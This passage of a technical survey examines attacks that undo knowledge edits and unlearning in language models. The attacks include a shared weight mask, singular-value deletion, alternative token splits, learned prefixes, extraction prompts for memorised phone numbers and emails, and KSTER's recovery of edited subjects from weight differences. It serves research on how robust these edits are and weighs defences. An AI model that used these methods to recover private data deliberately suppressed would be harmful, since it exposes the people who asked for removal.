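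| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 88% / 70% | 67% / 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer at most 7.2% of the time.

A model can prefer the original to the replacement without producing it. Suppose the masked model gives Dr Ruiz's private number a probability of 2%, the switchboard number 1% and some third number 30%. That counts as a preference for the original, but the model would output the third number. The last column is closer to what an attacker wants, because it compares the masked model's most likely next token with the base model's. On unseen edits, the two tokens matched 60% to 78% of the time.

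The unseen edits concerned different subjects, so the mask can't have learned their answers during training. But they involved the same ten relations, and the mask might have learned to favour common answers for those. In a test of ROME edits on ten new relations, the masked model still preferred the original answer 77% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama-3.2. The drop on Llama suggests that part of the effect depends on the relation.

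The mask undid some of the damage that ROME edits did to GPT-2 XL's predictions of ordinary text. The base model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 17.8. It averaged 44.5 after a ROME edit and 25.7 once the mask was applied. But on Llama-3.2 with MEMIT, the mask raised perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5.

Training the mask requires the base model's outputs, and anyone who has those doesn't need a mask. But the mask also works on edits it wasn't trained on, so someone with the base model could train one and give it to someone who has only an edited copy.

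### How an edit outcompetes the original answer

*One Mask to Rule Them All* attributes these results to what it calls overattention, the effect described earlier in which later layers respond so heavily to the edit's signal that the original answer never reaches the output.

ROME edits leave a strong signal. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's feed-forward contribution to the answer's score was about 35 times its usual size after an edit. The edited model gave its replacement answers an average probability of 0.87, while the base model had given the original facts 0.045.

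The mask's training objective did not include attention, yet the mask removed most of the excess attention in GPT-2 XL and all of the spike at layers 19 to 21 in Llama-3.2. In GPT-2 XL, the later feed-forward contributions stayed close to those of the base model. Only 18% of the weights the mask deleted had received large updates from ROME, so it did not just cancel the largest changes.

The study also applied the mask before editing with ROME and kept it in place throughout, which reduced editing success from 98% to 38%. It concludes that edits need this shared mechanism, and suggests using such a mask to protect a model from unwanted edits. The conclusion is a little too strong, because 38% of the edits still succeeded without the mechanism. A random mask of the same size would also be a useful comparison, since deleting any tenth of a layer's weights could make editing harder.

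### Removing the strongest parts of the edited matrix

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reverse edits without the base model, any training, or any information about what the operator changed. They use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces ordered by strength:

$$\hat{W} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \ldots \geq \sigma_r$$

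Each piece is a column times a row, like the update that ROME adds. If the edit is strong enough to dominate the matrix, it should appear among the first few pieces. Youssef and colleagues delete the first $k$ pieces and keep the rest.

A tiny example illustrates what this can and can't do. Suppose the original matrix has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and an edit adds 9 to the first entry:

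$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Deleting the strongest piece removes the edit and leaves the 2 unchanged, but it also removes the original 1. In a real model, the original answer then has to come from the rest of the matrix and the other layers.

In GPT2-XL, the strongest piece pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 is a perfect match). The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama-3, where the edit was spread over several pieces, so attackers have to delete more of them. The next table gives the best result for each model on 310 facts, each edited separately with ROME.

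| Model | Pieces deleted | Same next token as base model | Still gives the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

An attacker wouldn't know the best number of pieces to delete in advance, but this matters little, since deleting ten from every model gives 93.9%, 78.1%, 76.8% and 62.9%. Llama-3 did as well on six standard language tasks after the reversal as before.

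These percentages overstate how many facts came back, because they compare only the next token. For the prompt "Malha, in", the base GPT-J continued with "the state of São" and the reversed model with "the north of the country". Both begin with "the", so this counts as a match even though the location is different. In other examples, the reversed model gave the correct answer, such as Athens for the headquarters of the Greek army, or a wrong one, such as the United States instead of Canada for a singer's citizenship. But the reversal did move the whole output distribution much closer to the base model's. In GPT-J, the KL divergence between the two fell from 11.6 to 0.2.

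The same study introduces EditScope, a method for inferring an edit's inserted answer from the edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues made 600 single edits and put each edited matrix into the model in turn, with the same five meaningless tokens as input. They trained the other weights in that layer until the model output the answer that edit had inserted. On new edits, EditScope recovered the right answer 99.4% of the time for GPT2-XL, 96.5% for Llama-3 and 91.2% for Qwen2.5. On relations not used in training, accuracy was between 87% and 99.7%.

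In the phone number example, EditScope would find the switchboard number, which is public. Finding it could help an attacker work out what the operator edited, but it doesn't reveal the private number.

### Reversing only some of the edits

Deleting the strongest pieces removes useful corrections along with unwanted ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to reverse chosen edits and keep the others. Their method needs the edited model and a list of the questions whose edits should be reversed, but not the original answers.

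Their method shrinks individual entries within the strongest pieces instead of deleting whole pieces. Each entry of the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ gets an adjustable gate between 0 and 1, and each gated vector is then rescaled to its old length. Training sets the gates so that the model's output on the chosen questions resembles that of a model with the strongest pieces deleted. This second model stands in for the missing base model. A penalty discourages changes to hidden states except at the last token of the subject's name, where editors such as ROME insert their facts.

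Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits to each model, then reversed 50 of them using paraphrases of the edited prompts. In the CounterFact results below, a reversal counts as successful if the model's next token matches the base model's, and a kept edit counts as successful if the next token still matches the edited model's.

| Editor and model | Reversed edits, before | Reversed edits, after | Kept edits, after |
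|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 21% | 96% | 74% |
| ROME, Mistral-7B | 31% | 84% | 90% |
| ROME, Llama-3 (8B) | 28% | 76% | 84% |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 47% | 82% | 84% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 24% | 62% | 70% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3 (8B) | 21% | 59% | 55% |

MEMIT edits were harder to separate, probably because MEMIT spreads each one over several layers. With Llama-3, the reversal also changed the model's output for almost half of the edits it was meant to keep. A much simpler method, editing the chosen facts a second time towards the same stand-in, reversed 59% of them and kept 77% of the rest. On the zsRE questions, however, the second edit often did more damage than the gates. After ROME edits to GPT2-XL, it preserved only 47% of the edits it was meant to keep, while the gates preserved 77%.

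This precision is mostly useful to someone repairing a model, since an attacker who wants one private number has no reason to preserve the operator's other corrections. The results from the cruder stand-in model are more relevant to an attacker. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, that model matched the base Mistral-7B on 55% of the CounterFact questions but 98% of those from zsRE. With such a large gap between datasets, it is hard to treat the lower figure as evidence of erasure. The higher figure may also overstate recovery, because a model can begin its reply to a full question with a word like "The" whether or not it knows the answer.

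Jiang and colleagues argue that the first token largely determines the rest. When they made edited models begin with the base model's first token, the tokens that followed matched those of the base model 37% to 57% of the time, which is not enough to recover a phone number.

### Recovering a fact or teaching it again

Attackers can also retrain an edited model with ordinary fine-tuning, but this makes it harder to tell whether the model had kept the fact. If someone trains it on the sentence "Dr Ruiz's number is 555-0147" and it then repeats the number, it may have learned the number from that training. The attacker also gains nothing, because they already needed the number to write the training sentence.

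Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test whether removed facts are still in the weights by training the model on some of them and testing it on others that can't be guessed from the first set. Suppose an operator has removed 100 doctors' private phone numbers and an attacker already knows 60 of them. The attacker trains the model on those 60 and asks for the other 40. If the model answers correctly, the numbers must have been in the weights, because the training text can't have supplied them. This only works if the numbers don't follow a pattern. If the doctors all work at one clinic and their numbers share the first six digits, the model could learn most of each answer from the 60.

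With this design, Deeb and Roger recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning on information learned in pretraining. The attacker doesn't need to know the answers being recovered. The same is true of the shared mask, which is trained on some edits and reverses others. Deleting the strongest pieces of a matrix is an even cleaner test because it involves no training, so it can't teach the model anything.

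Another safeguard is to train on text unrelated to the missing facts. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore performance after two unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU. The models couldn't have learned the answers from unrelated text, so the two methods must have left the knowledge in place.

Training text on the same topic may omit an answer but still help the model guess it, especially on a multiple-choice test. To measure this effect, researchers can give the same training to a control model that never learned the facts. Any accuracy the control gains comes from the training text or from guessing, so only the edited model's gain beyond the control's is evidence of recovery.

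How the model learned a fact also matters. Deeb and Roger warn that unlearning may look more robust in tests on facts added by fine-tuning than it is for facts learned in pretraining. Rupa and Andy found that, at almost every layer of Pythia-70M, a probe trained to recognise text memorised in pretraining did no better than chance on a string they had added by fine-tuning. Benchmarks that add invented facts, such as TOFU, may therefore be poor predictors of how robustly a model unlearns a phone number it picked up from a web page.

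### Retraining a model on a planted secret

Rupa and Andy trained a four-layer transformer with about 810,000 parameters to recite a secret, then edited different parts of it to suppress the secret. To test relearning, they trained the edited models on the secret and counted the steps until the secret's probability passed 0.90. Relearning took one step after an edit to the attention weights that determine what information gets passed on, two after an edit to the embeddings, and three after an edit to the feed-forward weights, either alone or together with the attention weights. The unedited model took two steps.

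Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret that returns in one training step was never removed, but the step counts alone can't establish this. The training text contained the answer, and the test had no control model that had never seen the secret. The count for the unedited model is also odd, since that model could already recite the secret almost perfectly. The counts differ by only a step or two, so they are probably too coarse to rank the edits, though they do show that none of the edits made the secret hard to restore.

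By contrast, an attacker without the secret could not recover it by training the edited model on background text that never mentioned it. Over 50 steps, the edited model never assigned the secret a probability above 0.0026. The probability stayed below 0.016 in a randomly initialised control and above 0.999 in the unedited model. However, a probe could still perfectly distinguish memorised from unmemorised prompts in the edited model, so some trace of the memorisation had survived.

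This result doesn't contradict the recovery that Doshi and Stickland found. They tested much larger language models and different suppression methods, and a failure to recover one secret in a miniature network may not carry over. The attack was also mild, since it neither trained on other removed secrets, as Deeb and Roger did, nor directly manipulated the edited matrix.

### Knowledge left in the token embeddings

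Retraining may recover facts partly because the usual edits miss some of the weights that store them. As described earlier, Suslik and colleagues found that relearning was much less effective when they edited the embedding table as well as the feed-forward parts.

Suslik and colleagues' method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings of tokens such as "Harry" and "wand" into features that several tokens share, then subtracts only the features related to the concept. For Llama-3.1-8B, it changed at most 174 tokens per concept, or 0.14% of the vocabulary. They combined EMBER with three methods that edit feed-forward layers, then retrained the edited models on paragraphs about each concept that left out direct answers to the test questions. The accuracies below are averages over 18 concepts on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25% and the base model scored 84%.

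| Method | After removal | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 23% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22% | 47% |
| CRISP | 37% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 27% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29% | 35% |

RMU looked equally successful with and without the embedding edits until someone retrained the model.

The edit's content matters as well as its location. EMBER on its own reduced accuracy from 84% to 46%. Adding random noise of matching size to the same tokens' embeddings reduced it only to 77%, and replacing those embeddings with the average embedding reduced it to 70%. The embeddings therefore seem to hold some of the knowledge, or at least to give the later layers an important way to reach it. It is less clear how much of the remaining recovery is reteaching, because the paragraphs covered the same topics as the test.

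A knowledgeable attacker might also undo the embedding edits directly in models such as Gemma, which use one matrix as both the embedding table and the output matrix. EMBER edits only the embedding copy, because even small changes to the output matrix badly damaged the text the models produced. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could copy the intact output matrix back over the edited embeddings. This wouldn't work on Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate matrices.

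None of this is likely to help with a single phone number. The tests used broad concepts, such as baseball and the Second World War, which have distinctive words that an editor can target. A phone number has only ordinary digits, which are as poor a target here as in the output matrix. The only intervention Rupa and Andy found that defeated both recall and their probe was setting the embeddings of the secret's tokens to zero. But their small model reads text one character at a time, so it could no longer read those characters anywhere else. Suslik and colleagues caution that embeddings may not be an effective target for very narrow or rare concepts.

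## Tests that recover the old answer by changing only the input

An attacker can try to recover an edited model's original answers by changing only its input, not its weights. The 2023 rephrasing attack used ordinary paraphrases. Later studies added text before the question, split the question into unusual tokens, or trained a prefix that brings back the original answers.

### Contexts that bring back the original answer

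*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* describes a Llama-3 model edited with ROME to replace Joe Biden with Donald Trump as US president. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump". But when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, the model completes the same sentence with "Joe Biden". The paper calls an edit superficial if it works on ordinary prompts but fails in a context like this.

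The tests covered seven weight editors and three models, using three kinds of added context: a Wikipedia summary of the original answer, the original answer repeated, and a question linking the original answer to the subject. On Llama-3-8B with CounterFact facts, every editor succeeded on at least 94.9% of the edited prompts. The table gives the share of cases in which the edited model returned to the original answer when the context was added.

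| Editor | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| PMET | 70% | 67% | 39% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

An operator can't use these figures to estimate how often edits fail, because the researchers kept only cases that met their definition of superficial editing. All three contexts also contain the original answer, so an attacker using them against Dr Ruiz would have to type 555-0147 into the prompt. That could at most confirm a guess, and only if the model responded differently to the right number than to wrong ones.

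To find where the original answer comes back, the researchers copied hidden states from runs with the added context into runs without it. In the later layers, copying only the state at the prompt's last token made the original answer more probable than the replacement. They traced this to certain attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer, whose outputs favoured the original answer when read with the logit lens. Switching these heads off in the ROME-edited Llama-3 lowered the original answer's average probability from 57% to 36%, while the replacement's rose only from 16% to 21%.

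A few directions within these heads carried much of the signal. In one head at layer 27, the most important 5% of directions put the original answer among the top five tokens in 64% of cases and the replacement in 5%.

The paper concludes that the heads and their directions hold the original knowledge, but attention also copies information from earlier tokens, which here included the answer. A head that only repeated a name from the added text would produce similar results. Running the same tests with an unrelated name in the context would help distinguish copying from recall.

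### Negated and true/false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that weight editors mostly teach models the shortcut of outputting the new answer whenever the subject appears. In one of their examples, an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited models also complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

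They tested nine weight editors on four datasets, with 2,000 edits per dataset. On Llama-3-8B and a version of CounterFact, MEMIT produced the new answer for 98% of ordinary prompts and 69% of negated ones. They also reversed the test by training the edit on "is not English" and then asking the plain question. The model still answered "English" in 82% of these cases.

On the zsRE dataset, the edited Llama-3 gave the new answer to between 83% and 89% of negated prompts, but on WikiCounterFact it did so for only 4% to 8%. Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is therefore too strong. It would help to know how often the unedited model makes the same mistake, such as completing the negated Darrieux prompt with "French".

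In the other test, the edited models had to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. After MEMIT edits to CounterFact facts, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer 93% of the time when completing a sentence, but judged the same fact true only 37% of the time. On WikiCounterFact, no editor scored above 19% on this test.

A model that calls its new answer false may be falling back on the original fact, or it may have a general tendency to say "false". The score can't distinguish between these explanations because the correct response to every statement in this test was "true". Liu and colleagues set out to measure shortcuts and didn't check whether the original answer had returned.

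Neither study tested a memory-based editor. All seven editors in the superficial-editing tests change the model's weights. Liu and colleagues exclude GRACE because they consider it closer to document retrieval than to editing, and SERAC, WISE and T-Patcher because such systems keep growing as edits accumulate.

### Splitting the same text into different tokens

A tokenizer normally splits a text in one way, but its vocabulary usually allows many others. A name that normally reaches the model as "Ru" and "iz" could also arrive as "R" and "uiz". Models train on the normal splits, but they can often interpret the others too.

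The ROME update shows why an unusual split might get past an edit. For any key $k$ that reaches the edited matrix, the output is

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

When $k$ equals the key $k_*$ from the edit, the fraction is 1 and the edit acts at full strength. Splitting the subject's name differently produces a different key. If the fraction for that key is close to 0, the matrix returns nearly the same output as before the edit. The same reasoning applies to MEMIT, which also multiplies its update by the incoming key.

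In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) measured how often splitting the same prompt into different tokens recovers the original answer. They tested five models on six datasets, using five weight editors and one unlearning method that changes selected neurons. For each fact, they tried 30 random alternative splits. On average, 38.6% of these recovered the original answer, with rates from about 20% to 59% depending on the model, dataset and technique.

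Alternative splits also make an unedited model less reliable, so the average may overstate how much an edit changes. For facts about real authors, 70.1% of alternative splits gave the right answer on Llama-3 before any edit, and 43.8% still did after MEMIT edits. The edits therefore removed the original answer from little more than a third of the splits that had produced it.

Baser and colleagues turned this into an attack that needs no base model and no training. It searches for splits whose hidden states are moderately similar to those of the normal split. If the states are too similar, the edit still applies, and if they are too different, the model may fail to recall the fact. The attack discards outputs that contain the replacement answer and ranks the remaining answers by how often they occur. The original answer ranked first for 60.9% of facts and in the top five for 74.5%. With random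 splits, these figures were 30.7% and 36.9%.

The attacker must be able to choose the token sequence and read hidden states, as anyone with the weights can. A hosted service that accepts only text can prevent this by tokenizing the text itself and withholding the hidden states. Its users can change the tokens only by changing the text, for instance by misspelling a word, which the attack never does. The datasets also contain only public facts with mostly short answers, so it's unclear how well the attack would recover a whole phone number.

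As a defence, Baser and colleagues searched for a split that still revealed the original answer, edited the model again on that split, and repeated the process. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama-3:

| Method | Splits that recover the original answer | Change to nearby facts (MEMIT = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 32% | 1.0 |
| Repeated MEMIT, 2 rounds | 14% | 3.3 |
| Repeated MEMIT, 3 rounds | 9% | 6.7 |
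| Repeated MEMIT, 4 rounds | 4% | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 8% | 5.2 |

The side effects grew quickly as the edit covered more splits. Fine-tuning did better than three rounds of the defence on both measures, so the repeated edits are hard to recommend unless an operator needs the lowest possible leak rate. The last column covers only facts whose hidden states closely resemble those of the edited fact, so the damage to a typical fact is probably smaller.

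### A learned prefix that works across facts

The tokenization attack requires a new search for every fact. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single prefix, made of 16 vectors placed before the question, to recover original answers in general. A user can't type these vectors, or the tokens that Youssef and colleagues trained against in-context edits.

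The training used 1,000 edited CounterFact facts. It rewarded the edited model for giving the original answer, preferring it to the replacement, and matching the base model's output distribution. It also discouraged changes on unrelated text. The test used 1,000 other facts, three models and five weight editors. With the prefix, the edited model's most likely next token matched the base model's for 80% of the test facts, compared with 73% for the shared weight mask described earlier. Prefixes trained on one editor's edits also worked on the other editors' edits, with average match rates of 74% to 83%.

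A version made of ordinary text reached 49%. Someone without access to the weights could paste this text into a chatbot, but finding the text requires a search that uses the edited model's weights and the original answers to the training facts. On Llama-3, the text versions restored 44% to 48% of the base model's predictions. A similar search by Youssef and colleagues, for text that cancels in-context edits, almost completely failed on Llama-3.1, so success against weight edits may not carry over to in-context edits.

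At least 80% of the original facts may have survived the edits. The prefix is unlikely to have stored the answers itself, because its training never included the answers to the test facts and 16 vectors could hardly hold a thousand of them. But as with the weight mask, the prefix may have learned to favour common answers, and only the next token has to match.

Training the prefix without the base model changed recovery only slightly. When Baser and colleagues left out the training term that imitates the base model's output distribution, recovery after MEMIT edits went from 79% to 80% on GPT2-XL, from 80% to 75.5% on GPT-J, and from 84% to 82.5% on Llama-3. Training still required the original answers to the training facts.

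The same prefixes also helped unedited models, which is a harder problem for this conclusion. The average share of answers that a language model graded as correct rose from 35.8% to 55.1%. The share of outputs that began with the exact reference answer rose even more, from 21.1% to 50.9%. Part of the prefixes' effect is therefore to make a model state its answer immediately, which is unrelated to undoing an edit.

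The hidden states provide better evidence that the prefix also bypasses the edit. Without the prefix, the final hidden states of the edited and unedited models had cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.68 and 0.66 for the three models. When both versions received the same prefix, the similarities rose to between 0.987 and 0.993. If the prefix had only encouraged direct answers, the edit should have kept the two versions' hidden states apart.

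The edit's contribution at the edited layers also shrank by 64% to 87%, as ROME's formula implies it would if the prefix changed the incoming keys. But it shrank by a similar amount for facts that the prefix failed to recover. Weakening the edit is therefore not enough to recover a fact, because the model must also be able to retrieve the original.

### Extraction prompts for memorised personal data

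The tests so far used encyclopaedic facts. *Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) used personal data that models had memorised by accident. It drew 3,333 email addresses, 4,503 phone numbers and 4,550 web addresses from the Pile, the public training data of GPT-J and two smaller GPT-Neo models.

The tests used two kinds of prompt to extract personal details. One gave the model the 50, 100 or 200 tokens that came before the item in the training data. The other used only the person's name, in prompts such as "the phone number of [name] is". The unedited GPT-J gave 161 correct phone numbers when prompted with 200 tokens of training text, and none when prompted with names alone. It gave 537 correct email addresses with the training text, and at most 68 with any one name prompt. Asking GPT-J directly for Dr Ruiz's number would therefore probably fail even without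 an edit, but someone who had the right web page with the number removed might succeed.

Their method, PME, changes the weights so that the model gives a dummy such as "mail@domain.com" in place of the memorised item. It spreads the change over the layers in proportion to each layer's contribution to the final hidden state. They made all edits with the 200-token prompts, then tested whether the protection extended to other prompts. The table shows how many correct items GPT-J leaked.

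| Data and prompt | Unedited | PME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, 200 tokens | 537 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Email addresses, 50 tokens | 353 | 1 | 1 | 313 |
| Email addresses, most successful name prompt | 68 | 0 | 1 | 68 |
| Phone numbers, 200 tokens | 161 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Phone numbers, 100 tokens | 125 | 3 | 2 | 121 |
| Phone numbers, 50 tokens | 99 | 1 | 1 | 99 |

PME and MEMIT did about equally well on email addresses and phone numbers, but PME did much better on web addresses. With 50-token prompts, 2 of 112 web address leaks remained after PME and 39 after MEMIT. When Ruzzetti and colleagues edited all three kinds of data together, total leaks across the three prompt lengths fell from 2,179 to 5 with PME and 20 with MEMIT. PME also changed the model's output on unrelated text less than MEMIT did.

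An operator worried only about this kind of extraction could reasonably choose either weight editor for phone numbers. But the attacks produced only one output per prompt, always using the most likely next token, so they don't show what repeated sampling would find. They also didn't change the tokenization or use a learned prefix. Both of those methods recovered many facts that MEMIT had overridden, which is a good reason not to treat near-zero leakage here as erasure. These experiments didn't test PME against either method.

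### Which results apply to memory-based editors

GRACE, the only memory-based editor in these five studies, blocked all 161 phone numbers when the attacker used the exact prompts from the edits. But when the attacker used less of the training text, only the last 50 tokens of the same passages, the model gave all 99 numbers that it would have given without editing.

The shorter prompts evidently fell outside the radius of the stored keys. Ruzzetti and colleagues suggest that this narrow radius also explains why GRACE hardly changed the model's output on unrelated text. SERAC has a very different scope test, so GRACE's leak rate can't be generalized to all memory-based editors.

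The tokenization results should also apply to editors that compare hidden states, and the leaks could be worse. When an unusual split reduces the effect of a weight edit, the edit may still weaken the original answer, but a memory-based edit that isn't triggered has no effect. If every alternative split missed the scope test on the facts about real authors, 70.1% of the splits would recover the original answer from Llama-3, compared with the 43.8% measured after MEMIT. This matters little in practice, because anyone who can choose the tokens and read the hidden states can usually also remove the edit memory.

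The text prefix is a more realistic concern for a hosted service. Baser and colleagues left memory-based editors out of their study because an edit outside the weights raises no question about what the weights retain. But an outside user might still be able to get a query past the scope test by adding text. Sixteen extra tokens would change the hidden state that GRACE compares with its keys, and any other irrelevant text might do the same. If the query did get through, it would reach an unedited model. The learned vectors improved recall in unedited models, but nobody in these studies tested whether the text prefix does too.

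Added context like that used in the superficial-editing tests could also cause the scope test to classify a question as out of scope. The base model would then answer as it always had, so the account of attention heads overcoming an edit wouldn't apply. Negation could cause the opposite error, because a scope test that ignores the word "not" would apply the correction where it doesn't belong, giving a wrong answer without revealing the original one.

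## Tests that recover the edit itself

An edit meant to protect someone also records that a particular fact needed protecting. If the operator corrects the answer about Dr Ruiz's phone number after a deletion request, anyone who finds the correction learns that there was a number worth hiding. A correction to answers about a named person's criminal record or HIV treatment is more revealing, because it exposes the sensitive topic even if the base model never knew the right answer.

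The record also saves an attacker a lot of work. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* that someone with the old weights already has the sensitive information but can't practically search billions of parameters for it. With a list of 100 edits, the attacker knows which 100 questions to ask.

### The trace in a weight edit

KSTER, an attack by Sun and colleagues, reconstructs that list from the difference between the old and new weights. The attacker needs both sets of weights, the editing algorithm and its settings, and lists of candidate subjects and prompts that include the right ones. They also need the matrix $C$, which summarises the keys in ordinary text, but a rough estimate is enough. Against MEMIT, the attack worked about as well when $C$ was estimated from 100 text samples as from the usual 100,000.

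ROME changes a matrix by adding a column times a row, and the row contains the edited subject's key $k_*$, distorted by $C^{-1}$. Multiplying by $C$ removes the distortion:

$$\Delta W = \Lambda\, k_*^{\top} C^{-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta W\, C = \Lambda\, k_*^{\top}$$

Suppose keys have only two entries, Dr Ruiz's key is $(2, 4)$, and $C$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal. The row $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}$ is then $(2, 1)$. If the column is $(1, -2)$, the attacker sees this difference and multiplies it by $C$:

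$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W\, C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ -4 & -8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both rows of the result are multiples of $(2, 4)$. The attacker runs the base model on a list of doctors and compares their keys with that direction. Dr Ruiz's key is $(3, 5)$, because the attacker's prompt differs from the operator's, and its cosine similarity with $(2, 4)$ is 0.997. Another doctor's key, $(4, 1)$, has a similarity of 0.65. Without the multiplication by $C$, the attacker would have compared both keys with $(2, 1)$ and picked the wrong doctor, whose similarity would have been 0.98 against 0.84 for Dr Ruiz.

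The attacker can use the same prompt for every candidate because the key depends mostly on the subject's name. Sun and colleagues used "The mother tongue of {} is" throughout, and four other templates worked about as well.

MEMIT edits many facts at once, but its update has a similar form. If the columns of $K$ are the keys of $N$ edited subjects and $R$ holds the intended changes to the layer's output, then

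$$\Delta W\, C = R\,(I + K^{\top}C^{-1}K)^{-1}K^{\top}$$

Every row on the left is a mixture of the $N$ keys. The rank of the difference (the number of independent rows) normally reveals how many facts the operator edited. Singular value decomposition then gives $N$ perpendicular directions $V_N$ that span the same space as the keys, and the attack scores each candidate key $k$ by how much of it lies in that space:

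$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_N^{\top} k \rVert}{\lVert k \rVert}$$

The attacker's guesses are the $N$ highest-scoring candidates. AlphaEdit also projects its update away from directions used for ordinary knowledge, so the attack applies the same projection to the candidates before scoring them.

The table below shows the share of edited subjects the attack found in a list of 2,000 candidates after 100 edits. The second figure in each cell is for a simpler attack that uses only the models' output probabilities before and after the edit and picks the subjects for which they changed most.

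| Editor and dataset | GPT-J | Llama-3 (8B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 95% / 88% | 99% / 68% | 94% / 59% |
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 96% / 86% | 99% / 45% | 95% / 51% |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 99% / 92% | 99% / 69% | 98% / 58% |
| AlphaEdit, zsRE | 99% / 96% | 99% / 43% | 99% / 55% |

With ROME, the weight attack found the subject every time, though each result comes from only five single edits. Against MEMIT, expanding the list to 10 million names from the film database IMDb lowered the attack's success rate by at most three percentage points. An attacker therefore doesn't need to suspect Dr Ruiz in particular, and a large directory of names may be enough.

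### From the subject to the original answer

Knowing the subject, the attacker still has to work out which fact the operator changed. KSTER looks for the prompt on which the edited model has become much more certain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy $H$ of the next-token probabilities, and scores each candidate prompt by

$$\frac{H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{after}}}$$

The score is the fall in entropy divided by the entropy that remains (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). If the entropy for Dr Ruiz's phone number falls from 2 to 0.1, the score is 19. If the entropy for the doctor's birthplace falls from 2 to 1.8, the score is about 0.11.

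After 100 MEMIT edits, the right prompt ranked first among 1,000 candidates for 47% to 51% of CounterFact subjects, and in the top 20 for at least 94%. The zsRE questions were harder, with the right prompt ranked first for 8% to 33% and in the top 20 for 55% to 83%. The edits themselves caused some of the errors. For the band Anaal Nathrakh, the edited model became more confident on many prompts whose answer is a place, so the right prompt, about where the band was created, ranked only 17th.

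The attacker then asks the base model the recovered questions. Trying 20 prompts per subject recovered 74% to 81% of the original answers on CounterFact and 42% to 65% on zsRE. Using only the top-ranked prompt recovered 32% to 35% on CounterFact and 7% to 28% on zsRE. An attacker looking for private details could skip the ranking and ask the base model for each subject's phone number, address and email.

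Baser and colleagues object that the old model is usually unavailable after an edit, especially one that follows a deletion request. That is true if the operator never released the old model. But if the operator published it and later replaced it with the edited version, anyone who kept the first download has both. Baser and colleagues' attack, the search over unusual token splits described in the previous section, needs only the edited model. It also detected which facts had been modified, with an F1 score of 84.2%. But it checks one fact at a time, whereas the weight difference exposes a whole batch.

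### Hiding edited subjects among decoys

Sun and colleagues propose a defence called subspace camouflage, which mixes the keys of real but unrelated subjects into the update:

$$\tilde K = K + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert K \rVert}{\lVert K_{\text{decoy}} \rVert}\,K_{\text{decoy}}$$

They then compute a new update that has the same effect on the edited keys as the old one, but its rows point to the mixed keys $\tilde K$. A larger $\alpha$ hides the real subjects better but also disturbs the model more.

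With 100 MEMIT edits to Llama-3 and $\alpha = 5$, the average rank of the edited subjects on CounterFact went from 51 to 394 out of 2,000, while the share of successful edits stayed at about 95%. This substantially protected the edited subjects, but they still stood out, since a random order would give an average rank of about 1,000. ROME edits were harder to hide. Even at the strongest setting, the edited subject's average rank was 17 on CounterFact and 30 on zsRE, again out of 2,000.

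At $\alpha = 5$, the model's accuracy on facts about the decoys also fell, from 51% to 36% with MEMIT and from 52% to 22% with AlphaEdit. An operator protecting Dr Ruiz this way could make the model say false things about people who hadn't asked for any edit.

Sun and colleagues suggest that regulators could use KSTER to check that a company made only the corrections it claimed. But they also prove that nobody can tell from the structure of the weight difference alone whether an operator has used camouflage, so a company could use it to hide undisclosed edits from the audit.

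### What an edit memory contains

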